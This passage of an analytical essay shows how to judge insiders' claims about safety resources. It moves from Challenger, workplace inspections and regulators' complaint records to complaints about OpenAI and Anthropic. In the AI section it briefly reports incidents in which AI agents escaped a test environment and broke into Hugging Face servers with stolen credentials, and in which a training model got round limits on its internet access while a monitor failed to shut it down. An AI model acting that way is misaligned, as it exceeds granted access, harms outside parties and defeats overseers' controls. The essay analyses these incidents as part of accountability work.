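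Vaughan sees the same forces at work on the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers hurried to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and faxed their charts without first checking them together. NASA's managers then found errors in them. While Thiokol was off the line, people at the other two sites expected the launch to be stopped, but the engineers in Utah did not know that. According to Vaughan, all but one of those engineers ended the call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe.

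The House Committee on Science and Technology mostly blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, which it called the "fundamental problem". It disagreed with the Rogers Commission's emphasis on poor communication, because information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management. Nobody had suggested grounding the shuttle, and NASA had settled on a 27-month repair programme while flights continued. The committee thought that the engineers' faulty analysis came first, and that weak safety staff had compounded the error by failing to criticise it.

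Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is disputable. The Commission cited a NASA document that required Marshall to tell the shuttle programme's managers in Houston about any launch constraint, and found that Marshall had not done so. The House committee thought that Marshall's shuttle projects director "may have violated" another policy by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. Vaughan replies that NASA documents show the managers followed the rules. NASA's reporting rules were scattered across so many documents that managers could plausibly have followed one and broken another. Her wider account doesn't depend on whether they broke a rule, because engineers can get used to damage whether or not their managers report it properly.

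Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure overrode safety | Notes by managers who thought a launch was dangerous and approved it to keep to the schedule | Managers accepting long delays over other faults they considered dangerous |
| Danger became routine | Limits on damage that grew flight by flight, with private notes as confident as the official ones | Private notes showing that managers did not believe the official analysis |
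| Technical judgement was poor | Independent engineers reaching a different conclusion from the same data, without knowing the outcome | Independent engineers making the same mistake |

No document has come to light showing that managers knowingly gambled. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA had stopped flights, sometimes for months, when it saw a fault such as bad wiring as a clear threat. Those examples come from after Challenger, but they suggest that managers would accept a delay if they believed the danger was real. The House committee's view has some support, because Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called the joint unacceptable in 1977. A better judgement was therefore possible at the time, though Ray was not an outsider looking at the data afresh.

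The explanations also overlap, because pressure can distort technical judgement. Vaughan's version of pressure is particularly hard to disprove, because it is equally consistent with managers who admit feeling pressure and managers who sincerely deny it. A proper test would compare how similar engineers treated similar faults under tight and relaxed schedules.

A larger safety staff is not an obvious cure under any of the three explanations. If managers were gambling, safety staff needed the power to stop a launch. If everyone had got used to the damage, NASA needed people who weren't used to it, and if the engineering was poor, it needed better engineers.

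### How the Columbia board used Vaughan's account

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted much of Vaughan's explanation and applied it to the foam that struck Columbia. The Board found that before both accidents, engineers had treated each flight that survived some damage as evidence that the next one could survive it too. It compared their growing tolerance to an "elastic waistband". Richard Feynman had likened flying with known faults to Russian roulette, but the Board thought this made sense only in hindsight, because NASA's managers, unlike someone playing Russian roulette, believed each launch was safe.

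The Board gave money and deadlines more weight than Vaughan had. It wrote that NASA's official view of a risk determined what managers did about it, but that the schedule and a "shoestring budget" were "equally influential". It also insisted that individuals remained accountable for their decisions.

It described another way staff cuts can do harm. Employees notice when their leaders praise safety while cutting safety jobs, and they may conclude that efficiency matters more. A cut could then make the remaining staff less careful, even if the people who left would never have spotted the hazard. This is plausible but would be very hard to prove for any particular decision.

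The Board's agreement with Vaughan is not entirely independent support for her theory. Columbia Magazine reports that she was invited to sit on the Board, and the Board's notes list her among the academics cited. However, the Board found one difference that she could not have predicted from Challenger. Booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but investigators found nothing similar about the foam.

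### Do more inspectors reduce accidents?

Accident investigators study a single case, so they have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who study many workplaces can estimate this better by comparing inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected.

California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected firms (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that inspections had reduced sales or employment.

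The study was not quite a randomised trial. The US Department of Labor notes in its review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms. The department rated the evidence of cause as "moderate", although injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

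The same three researchers later studied a true lottery run by OSHA, the federal agency, among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that serious injuries fell by 3 per cent at the workplaces that OSHA selected, and by 4 per cent at those it actually visited. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, which gives

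$3,400 ÷ 0.8 = $4,250

for each injury prevented, before counting what employers spent.

A further analysis of the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. The longer period probably explains part of the difference. The analysis also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces better. When an insider complains of too few inspectors, better planning may therefore solve part of the problem.

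*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces whose injury rates were just above an OSHA cutoff with almost identical ones just below it. OSHA gave priority to those above the cutoff, so they were much more likely to be inspected. An inspection reduced the more serious injuries and illnesses by about 1.6 a year for every 100 full-time workers, or roughly 20 per cent. Li and Singleton call this a high estimate that applies only to workplaces near the cutoff. Most earlier studies had found little or no effect.

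Together, these studies suggest that inspections prevent a modest share of injuries. If an inspection cuts injuries by 9.4 per cent, there is only about a one in eleven chance that it would have prevented any particular injury at an uninspected workplace. Across many workplaces, these small chances can add up to a strong case for hiring inspectors, but they don't show that a shortage of inspectors caused a given accident.

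The studies also examined visits by an outside regulator and fairly common injuries, while NASA's losses were rare. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights. An experiment would need about 94,000 flights at each staffing level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9.4 per cent improvement on that record.

Banking provides better evidence about a sudden loss of staff. In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations (*thrifts*) in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department refused to move, which left two field agents for almost 500 thrifts.

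The rules had not changed, so researchers could separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of weaker regulation. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) found that the affected thrifts took on much more risk than thrifts elsewhere. The increase stopped two years later, when examiners arrived from other parts of the country. A later version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), concluded that the loss of oversight had made failures more likely and more expensive, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

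This is the strongest evidence here that a staffing cut can cause harm. A slump in the oil industry also hurt Texas in the 1980s and may have contributed to some failures, but it does not easily explain why the extra risk-taking stopped once examiners returned. The cut was extreme, at 77 per cent of the department, and the staff who left had been watching other companies, which put them in a stronger position than an engineer who checks her own employer's work.

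For Facebook, the nearest evidence concerns a German law that fines social media companies for failing to remove hateful posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful after the law took effect. Hate crimes against refugees fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. The paper's 2022 version attributes part of the fall to attackers finding it harder to coordinate, since attitudes to refugees had not changed. Stronger moderation can therefore reduce violence, but the result doesn't show how many moderators a company needs or whether better software could have the same effect.

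### When a court needs proof of cause

Because cause is so hard to prove, an insider's evidence may be useless in a lawsuit that requires such proof but enough in one about false statements, which can succeed without proof of injury. New Mexico won its second trial against Meta by showing that most of the public statements at issue about Facebook were deceptive. The fraud charge against Boeing concerned what the company had told the FAA, so prosecutors would not have needed to prove that the deception caused a crash. Judge O'Connor considered that question only to decide whether the victims' relatives had legal rights in the case.

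Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove that it probably would not have happened if the company had taken proper care. At the invented valve factory, 60 inspectors let through 568 of every 1,000 faulty valves. Suppose a court decides that the factory should have kept all 100 inspectors. They would have caught 288 of those 568 valves, or 50.7 per cent, so an injured customer would just win. If the court decides that 95 inspectors would have been enough, the figure is

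252 ÷ 568 ≈ 44.4%,

and the customer would lose. Real courts rarely rely on percentages alone, and a log showing that nobody had checked this particular valve would greatly strengthen the customer's case. But a difference of five inspectors would be enough to change the result.

Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight must show bad faith as well as cause. The Delaware judge who dismissed the case over the door plug thought it seemed undisputed that poor manufacturing had caused the blowout.

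## How often insider safety claims are upheld

Famous cases make insiders look more reliable than they usually are. An engineer who warns about a seal that then works for 20 years never testifies to a presidential commission, and few people would have heard of Roger Boisjoly if Challenger had landed safely. Most of Boeing's insiders became well known after two aircraft had crashed or a third had lost its door plug. Haugen became well known because she had copied so many documents.

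The effect can be large. Suppose employees in some industry make 1,000 safety complaints, of which 200 are correct. One in ten correct complaints becomes famous, because an accident follows or documents come out, but only one in 200 mistaken ones does. The public hears about 20 correct complaints and four mistaken ones, so the share of famous complaints that are correct is

20 ÷ (20 + 4) ≈ 83%,

although only 20 per cent of all the complaints are.

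Agencies that handle complaints offer a fairer sample, since most of their cases never make the news. But their figures leave out employees who are too frightened to report a danger and those whose employer fixes a problem as soon as they mention it.

### Three agencies' records

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* covers complaints about reactors and businesses that handle radioactive materials. The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023) covers safety disclosures by FAA staff and by employees of the companies it certifies. Malone analysed several years of these FAA reports for the Seattle Times in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*. OSHA publishes the outcomes of retaliation complaints, including those under AIR21 for aviation and Sarbanes-Oxley for corporate fraud.

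| Complaints | Period | What counts as upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns about reactors | 2020 to 2024 | Regulator substantiated the concern | About 22% |
| Concerns about radioactive materials | 2020 to 2024 | Regulator substantiated the concern | About 47% |
| Aviation safety, all disclosures | Year to September 2022 | Violation of a regulation, order or standard | 15 of 154 (9.7%) |
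| Aviation safety, investigations with a clear result | Year to September 2022 | The same | 15 of 37 (40.5%) |
| Aviation safety, newspaper analysis | 2020 to 2023 | Violation | 8.5% of 728 |
| Aviation retaliation | October 2017 to September 2023 | Finding for the employee | 13 of 484 (2.7%) |
| Aviation retaliation | The same | Finding or settlement | 94 of 484 (19.4%) |
| Corporate fraud retaliation | The same | Finding for the employee | 9 of 803 (1.1%) |
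| Corporate fraud retaliation | The same | Finding or settlement | 165 of 803 (20.5%) |

The 22 per cent for reactors is a share of individual concerns, and one complaint typically contains between one and three of them. A separate list, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, includes a whole complaint if the agency has substantiated at least one concern in it. If a complaint raises three concerns, and each independently has a 22 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

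1 − 0.78³ ≈ 53%.

The agency could report either figure for the same complaints. It separately lists substantiated complaints that led to regulatory action, such as a violation or an order, so a complaint can be substantiated without anyone facing a penalty.

The nuclear figures also mix different kinds of complaint. Retaliation was the largest category in 2024. By the end of April 2025, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had upheld none of that year's retaliation complaints, though most of those it thought worth investigating were still open. Nearly half of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing came from the companies themselves, not from whistleblowers.

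What investigators find may also depend on whom they interview. At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in 2024, inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns. Another team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not raise a nuclear safety concern through their managers. If the agency had relied on the first interviews, it might have rejected a complaint that turned out to be right.

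The share of claims upheld at the FAA depends heavily on which cases are counted. In the year to September 2022, 32 investigations were still open or under review, and many other disclosures never reached an investigation. Four of the 15 violations came from reports by FAA employees, and the FAA summarised all four in almost identical words as a failure to deal with a passenger airline's safety problems. If all four concerned the same airline, the FAA upheld 12 of 34 separate matters, or 35 per cent.

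Malone found that the FAA had dismissed nearly four in ten complaints before establishing the facts. It dismissed some for lack of information and others for repeating an allegation already under investigation. A correct complaint could therefore count as a failure if someone else had made it first. According to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the FAA disputed parts of the analysis and said it investigated more complaints than the newspaper claimed.

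The retaliation figures are the least useful because they don't measure whether the danger was real, and most of the successes are settlements. GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded in an earlier review that OSHA's data somewhat overstated how well whistleblowers did. The Sarbanes-Oxley figures also don't reliably show how often fraud whistleblowers are right. In 89 of the 803 cases, the employee took the complaint to federal court before the Labor Department had finished with it.

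None of these figures isolates claims about resources. In 2022 the FAA upheld a similar claim, that a manufacturer had improperly removed quality inspections. But the FAA was looking for broken rules, so claims that a legal number of inspectors is too small would probably be upheld less often.

### Kenneth Abbott and the Atlantis platform

Investigators rejected Kenneth Abbott's warning about Atlantis, a BP oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, although he had a good deal of evidence for it. Abbott was a contractor who worked on updating the platform's documents in 2008 and 2009. In April 2009 he sued BP under the False Claims Act, alleging that it lacked engineer-approved drawings of equipment on the seabed. In June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded at another BP site, he told a congressional subcommittee that Atlantis could be a "ticking time bomb".

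Some of Abbott's evidence dated from before the dispute. His predecessor, Barry Duff, had helped create a spreadsheet of the project's drawings. Abbott drew on it when he told Congress that engineers had never approved 98 per cent of the components in the valve assemblies on top of the wells. In August 2008 Duff had warned two colleagues by email that handing over unreviewed drawings could lead to "catastrophic Operator errors". BP's ombudsman agreed that the project had not followed its internal plan, and told Abbott that others had shared his concern about the drawings.

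The offshore regulator, then called BOEMRE, assigned eight engineers to review more than 3,400 drawings and related documents. It also interviewed 29 BP employees and contractors. *BP's Atlantis Oil and Gas Production Platform* (BOEMRE, 2011) confirmed that BP's project files were badly organised, but found that the platform's operators did not rely on them. BP had given the operators a separate set of drawings before production began. The spreadsheet's labels were also misleading, because one contractor typically marked its drawings of finished equipment "design" instead of "as built". BP had broken a rule by failing to file some revised drawings of safety systems, but BOEMRE called Abbott's core allegations unsupported.

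The spreadsheet and the email were evidence that BP's files were disorganized. But Abbott wrongly assumed that the people running the platform depended on those files, and BOEMRE thought he had not been in a position to judge whether the disorganization made Atlantis unsafe.

One reason to doubt the investigation is that BOEMRE, under an earlier name, had approved the platform, so it was partly judging its own work. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *BP Atlantis* (2013) did not substantiate a complaint that the investigation was flawed, but it found that BOEMRE had deliberately kept the investigation narrow, which displeased the structural engineers on the team. Staff still disagreed about whether some platform rules applied to seabed equipment.

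Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a judge ruled against Abbott in August 2014, partly because he had seen only "working papers". In a motion published by Earthjustice, Abbott's side replied that the inspector general had questioned BOEMRE's findings and that Abbott had reviewed the underlying documents while at BP. The Fifth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2017. The law firm Liskow (2017) explains that the court applied a demanding test of whether the alleged false statements were material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decisions. The result of that test is weak evidence of whether the platform was safe. BOEMRE's discovery that operators had a separate set of drawings is much better evidence against Abbott's main claim.

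### From a base rate to a single complaint

Anyone who hears a new complaint can start from a base rate and use Bayes' rule to adjust it as evidence arrives. For each piece of evidence, they estimate how often it would appear if the complaint were right and divide that by how often it would appear if the complaint were wrong. The result is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the current odds that the complaint is right by this ratio gives the new odds. The likelihood ratios used here are illustrative guesses.

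Suppose a former inspector says that the invented valve factory is breaking its own rules by shipping unchecked valves. The 22 per cent for reactor concerns is a tolerable starting point because it covers five years and measures whether the concerns were right, though it comes from a different industry. At that rate, 22 of 100 such complaints would be right and 78 wrong, so the starting odds that the inspector is right are 22 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.28.

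The inspector then produces an email, sent a year before the dispute, warning the director about unchecked valves. Suppose such emails exist for 40 per cent of correct complaints and 10 per cent of mistaken ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. Among the original 100 complaints, 8.8 correct ones and 7.8 mistaken ones would have an email, so the probability that this one is right becomes

8.8 ÷ (8.8 + 7.8) ≈ 53%.

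Duff's email is a reason not to set the ratio much higher, because a mistaken complaint can come with a genuine warning.

Suppose a second inspector then makes the same allegation. If she is relying on what she saw herself, she might speak up in, say, 60 per cent of cases where the allegation is right and 20 per cent where it is wrong. That likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability that the allegation is right to 77 per cent. If she is only repeating what the first inspector told her, she might speak up 60 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, and her support would not change the probability.

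If there is an even chance that she is repeating the story, she would speak up in 60 per cent of correct cases and in

(20% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 40%

of mistaken ones. The ratio falls to 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and the probability rises only to 63 per cent. Abbott's case had a similar weakness. His side hired an engineer, Michael Sawyer, whose review drew on the same spreadsheet, so Sawyer's agreement was not fully independent support.

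Finally, the factory responds. A statement that it takes safety seriously would be almost no evidence about the complaint, because the factory would probably issue one whether the complaint was right or wrong. Boeing told Malone that investigations had found none of the whistleblowers' claims about aircraft safety valid, but such a denial is hard to check without figures. Suppose instead that the valve factory publishes its daily output alongside matching inspection records that outsiders can examine. If 10 per cent of companies would do this when a complaint was right and 50 per cent when it was wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.2.

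| Evidence so far | Probability if the second inspector is independent | Probability if there is an even chance she is repeating the story |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 22% | 22% |
| Dated email | 53% | 53% |
| Second inspector | 77% | 63% |
| Specific denial with numbers | 40% | 25% |

The choice of base rate can matter as much as the evidence. The same 15 violations give two FAA base rates, 9.7 per cent and 40.5 per cent. With two independent inspectors and the same email and denial, the final probability is 21 per cent using the lower rate and 62 per cent using the higher one.

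## Applying the same tests to claims about AI developers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can review five years of complaints about reactors and count how many it upheld. There is no comparable record for complaints about AI companies, so anyone judging one has to look more closely at what it alleges. Several people have left OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, and complained publicly about safety, but only some alleged that a safety function lacked resources.

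### The promise of 20 per cent

AI safety researchers test their ideas by training and running models on expensive chips. A team with enough staff but too few chips can't do much, so insiders complain about shortages of computing power, or *compute*, as well as staff.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that its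 share of compute never came close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. OpenAI also said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Neither Altman nor OpenAI said in these replies how much compute the team had received.

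Whether the team got less than OpenAI had promised depends on what the promise meant. Suppose an invented developer has secured 100,000 chips for the next four years and makes the same promise. The wording allows at least three readings:

| Reading of the promise | Chips for safety research |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the chips throughout | 20,000 every year |
| A fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years | 5,000 every year |
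| A fifth of four years' compute, mostly later | 2,000 in the first year, then 26,000 a year |

Kahn's sources could therefore be right even if OpenAI was on course to keep a promise of the second or third kind when it closed the team after ten months. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the invented developer had 400,000 chips by the fourth year, 20,000 would be 5 per cent of its total.

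The 20 per cent figure doesn't show how much compute the work needed, because OpenAI published no calculation behind it. Leike's remark is better evidence of a shortage, since he ran the team and would have known which experiments were waiting for chips. But he didn't describe any of them, and he joined Anthropic later that month.

If OpenAI's leaders refused the requests, they knew that the team wanted more, just as Facebook's leaders knew that Nick Clegg had asked for 45 people. But Congress released Clegg's emails, while the evidence about Superalignment comes mostly from anonymous sources. Those sources had a good reason to stay anonymous. Vox reported in May 2024 that former OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

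A broken promise isn't necessarily a lie. To prove that OpenAI misled people, someone would need evidence that its leaders never meant to keep the promise, or that they continued to repeat it after deciding to break it. The judge who set Meta's $25 billion penalty in New Mexico had similar evidence.

The claim is weakest on harm. The Superalignment team was preparing for systems more capable than any that existed in 2023, and nobody has traced an injury to its shortage of chips. At most, the shortage delayed research that might have helped later.

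### Robinson's complaint about time and expertise

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, overseen the writing of safety reports on 12 launches, and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. He was therefore well placed to see how carefully OpenAI prepared for a launch.

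His main complaint was about haste. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he believes it needs. This is a claim about resources, since time is a resource, but it is vague. It would be much easier to test if he had said how many days his colleagues had for each set of safety tests and how many they had asked for.

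Robinson was more specific about expertise. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, he wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control in finance. Employment records could settle whether OpenAI had any such people. Suppose it had five, and Robinson had met a fifth of the staff at random. The chance that he would have missed all five is

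0.8⁵ ≈ 33%,

so "never met" is some way short of "there were none". However, people with that background would probably have worked on safety, where he was much more likely to meet them.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI needed them. Robinson thinks AI companies should operate like nuclear plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Events that summer gave his view some support. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and then, 爱范儿 reports, disclosed another failure. A model in training had got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff. This shows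 that a safeguard failed, but not that the team behind it was too small or lacked the right experience.

OpenAI disclosed these failures, so its leaders knew about them, and it is harder to argue that the company hid them. Robinson mainly blamed the company's culture, not dishonesty. The break-in at Hugging Face affected an outside company, so his complaint involves a real incident as well as a future danger. An investigator who blamed a shortage of time or expertise would still have to show that a slower or more experienced team would have found the weakness in the test environment, and that managers would have fixed it.

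OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This does not answer Robinson's point about expertise. Stronger evidence in OpenAI's favour is that, in the week he went public, it shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This shows that safety tests could stop a launch at OpenAI, though one case can't show that the company usually takes enough care.

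Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much of its stock they own and have sold. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't necessarily discredit them, because a former employee who still owns shares stands to lose money if the criticism damages the company.

### Complaints that are mainly about something else

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes him as writing that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was "acting responsibly". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he thought both companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on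 safety.

Coxon wasn't a safety researcher, and he didn't complain in his posts about any safety team's headcount, budget or chips. His accusation could be true even if nobody had starved a safety function, because a company can race its rivals while employing a large safety staff.

Neither company replied to the Associated Press before it published its story, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Senior people at Anthropic then largely agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on *alignment* (making AI systems behave as people intend), said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably meaning a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Anthropic's chief executive,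 Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

These replies could embarrass Anthropic, so they are good evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously. They don't help much in judging staffing, since the company may have no plan either because it hired too few people to make one or because nobody yet knows how.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, mainly raises a question about retaliation. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and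 Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni was working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. The three wrote to the company's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Their concern about disagreement comes close to a resource claim about authority, since safety staff who are afraid to object have less power to stop anything, but they don't allege a shortage of people, money or compute.

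Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more harshly because of what they told METR. The missing fact is what kind of information OpenAI accused them of mishandling. 爱范儿 quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, as writing that this mattered a great deal, although safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. Sharing the design of an unreleased model would be a much better reason to fire someone than sharing the results of a failed safety test with the evaluator investigating it.

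### Where someone could test these claims now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bans materially false statements about those risks and about whether a company is following its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

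The law doesn't set a minimum number of safety staff or amount of compute, so a claim about resources would have to rely on the company's own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test before every launch, and its safety team has too few people to run it, an employee could report a violation. Saying only that the team needs more researchers would probably not be enough.

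SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. That description probably excludes Coxon. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the power to investigate. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on the list, so Korbak's conversations with it might not be protected, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. The employee and the employer each have to prove much the same things as they would in an aviation case.

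State attorneys general can also use consumer protection law, as New Mexico did against Meta. A state could win such a case against an AI company without proving anything about staffing, but discovery might turn up requests like Clegg's for safety staff.

Companies that want to sell shares to the public face another test, because investors can sue over materially false statements in their filings. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in September 2026, according to Fortune. If either company's filing stated the share of its compute spent on safety research, investors could hold the company to that number far more easily than to a promise in a blog post.

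An outside evaluator can also examine a company, but only if the company consents. Chan writes that METR released a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. An evaluator with enough access could count a safety team's staff and chips, though the company could limit what the evaluator saw.

Federal law offers less help in testing such claims. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. Neither measure would test a claim about safety staffing. President Trump strongly opposes regulation and calls the idea that AI is dangerous a "hoax", according to Japan Today. After a White House meeting, AI executives committed instead to internal controls and to bringing in outside analysts.

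### The records that would settle a resource claim

| Record | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation logs | How many chips each team received and used, and when | A company may label ordinary product work as safety research |
| Refused requests | What a team asked for, who refused and why | Teams may ask for more than they need |
| Headcount by team and date | Whether a team grew or shrank | People may move to other teams and carry on the same work |
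| Minutes of launch reviews | Whether safety staff asked for more time or objected, and what managers decided | Staff may raise doubts privately, or not at all |

The log and the requests are most useful together. Suppose a safety team at the invented developer asks for 10,000 chips and receives 4,000, or 40 per cent. If the other teams asked for 240,000 and received 96,000, they also got 40 per cent, and the company had too few chips for everyone. If the other teams received 216,000, or 90 per cent, the company favoured them. The safety team could have too few chips to do its work in either case, but only the second would show that managers had given it lower priority. The log would also show whether the team had left any of its 4,000 chips idle.

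Testing a claim about headcount requires knowing why people left as well as how many. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained. But he described people giving up individually, not managers cutting jobs. Hiring records would show whether OpenAI tried to replace them.

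Minutes of launch reviews would be the best test of Robinson's complaint about haste and of Anthropic's statement about safety and speed. An investigator could use them to count how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one. If there were no requests, the result would be hard to interpret, because the staff might have been satisfied or might have thought it pointless to ask.

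### Where the older cases are a poor guide

Nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a superintelligent system safe, or whether any number would succeed, whereas a time study can show how long it takes to inspect a valve. People also disagree about what counts as safety work. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. If the invented developer uses 4,000 of its 100,000 chips on research that has no purpose except safety, and 12,000 on work with both purposes, it could truthfully put the safety share at 4 or 16 per cent.

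Narrower claims are easier to judge. If a company's monitoring system produces 1,000 alerts a day and its reviewers can read 300, the company has too few reviewers, too many false alarms or both. Unlike a complaint about long-term alignment research, a complaint about alert reviewers or pre-launch tests can therefore be checked in much the same way as one about factory inspectors.

AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). OpenAI chose METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, whereas Boeing had no say in who investigated the door plug. SB 53 makes developers report serious incidents to California's emergency services office, which has no staff of specialist accident investigators like the NTSB's.

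NASA's safety workforce could be traced back to 1970, but AI companies reorganise so often that a team may not last a year. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, then broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for highly capable AI, in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. An investigator would have to follow people and projects from one team to the next. Headcount is also becoming less informative because AI now does some of the work. A safety team could keep all its staff and still fall behind if other teams received far more compute to run AI agents.

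AI complaints may be easier to test in one respect. Managers at Thiokol and Boeing disputed how serious the danger was, but Amodei has publicly accepted much of Coxon's warning, so he could hardly claim later that he hadn't been told. The dispute would be about whether Anthropic did enough, and so far there is little history of inspections to compare its response with. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of whistleblower reports received under SB 53. These summaries would provide a base rate only if they also included how many of the reports turned out to be right.
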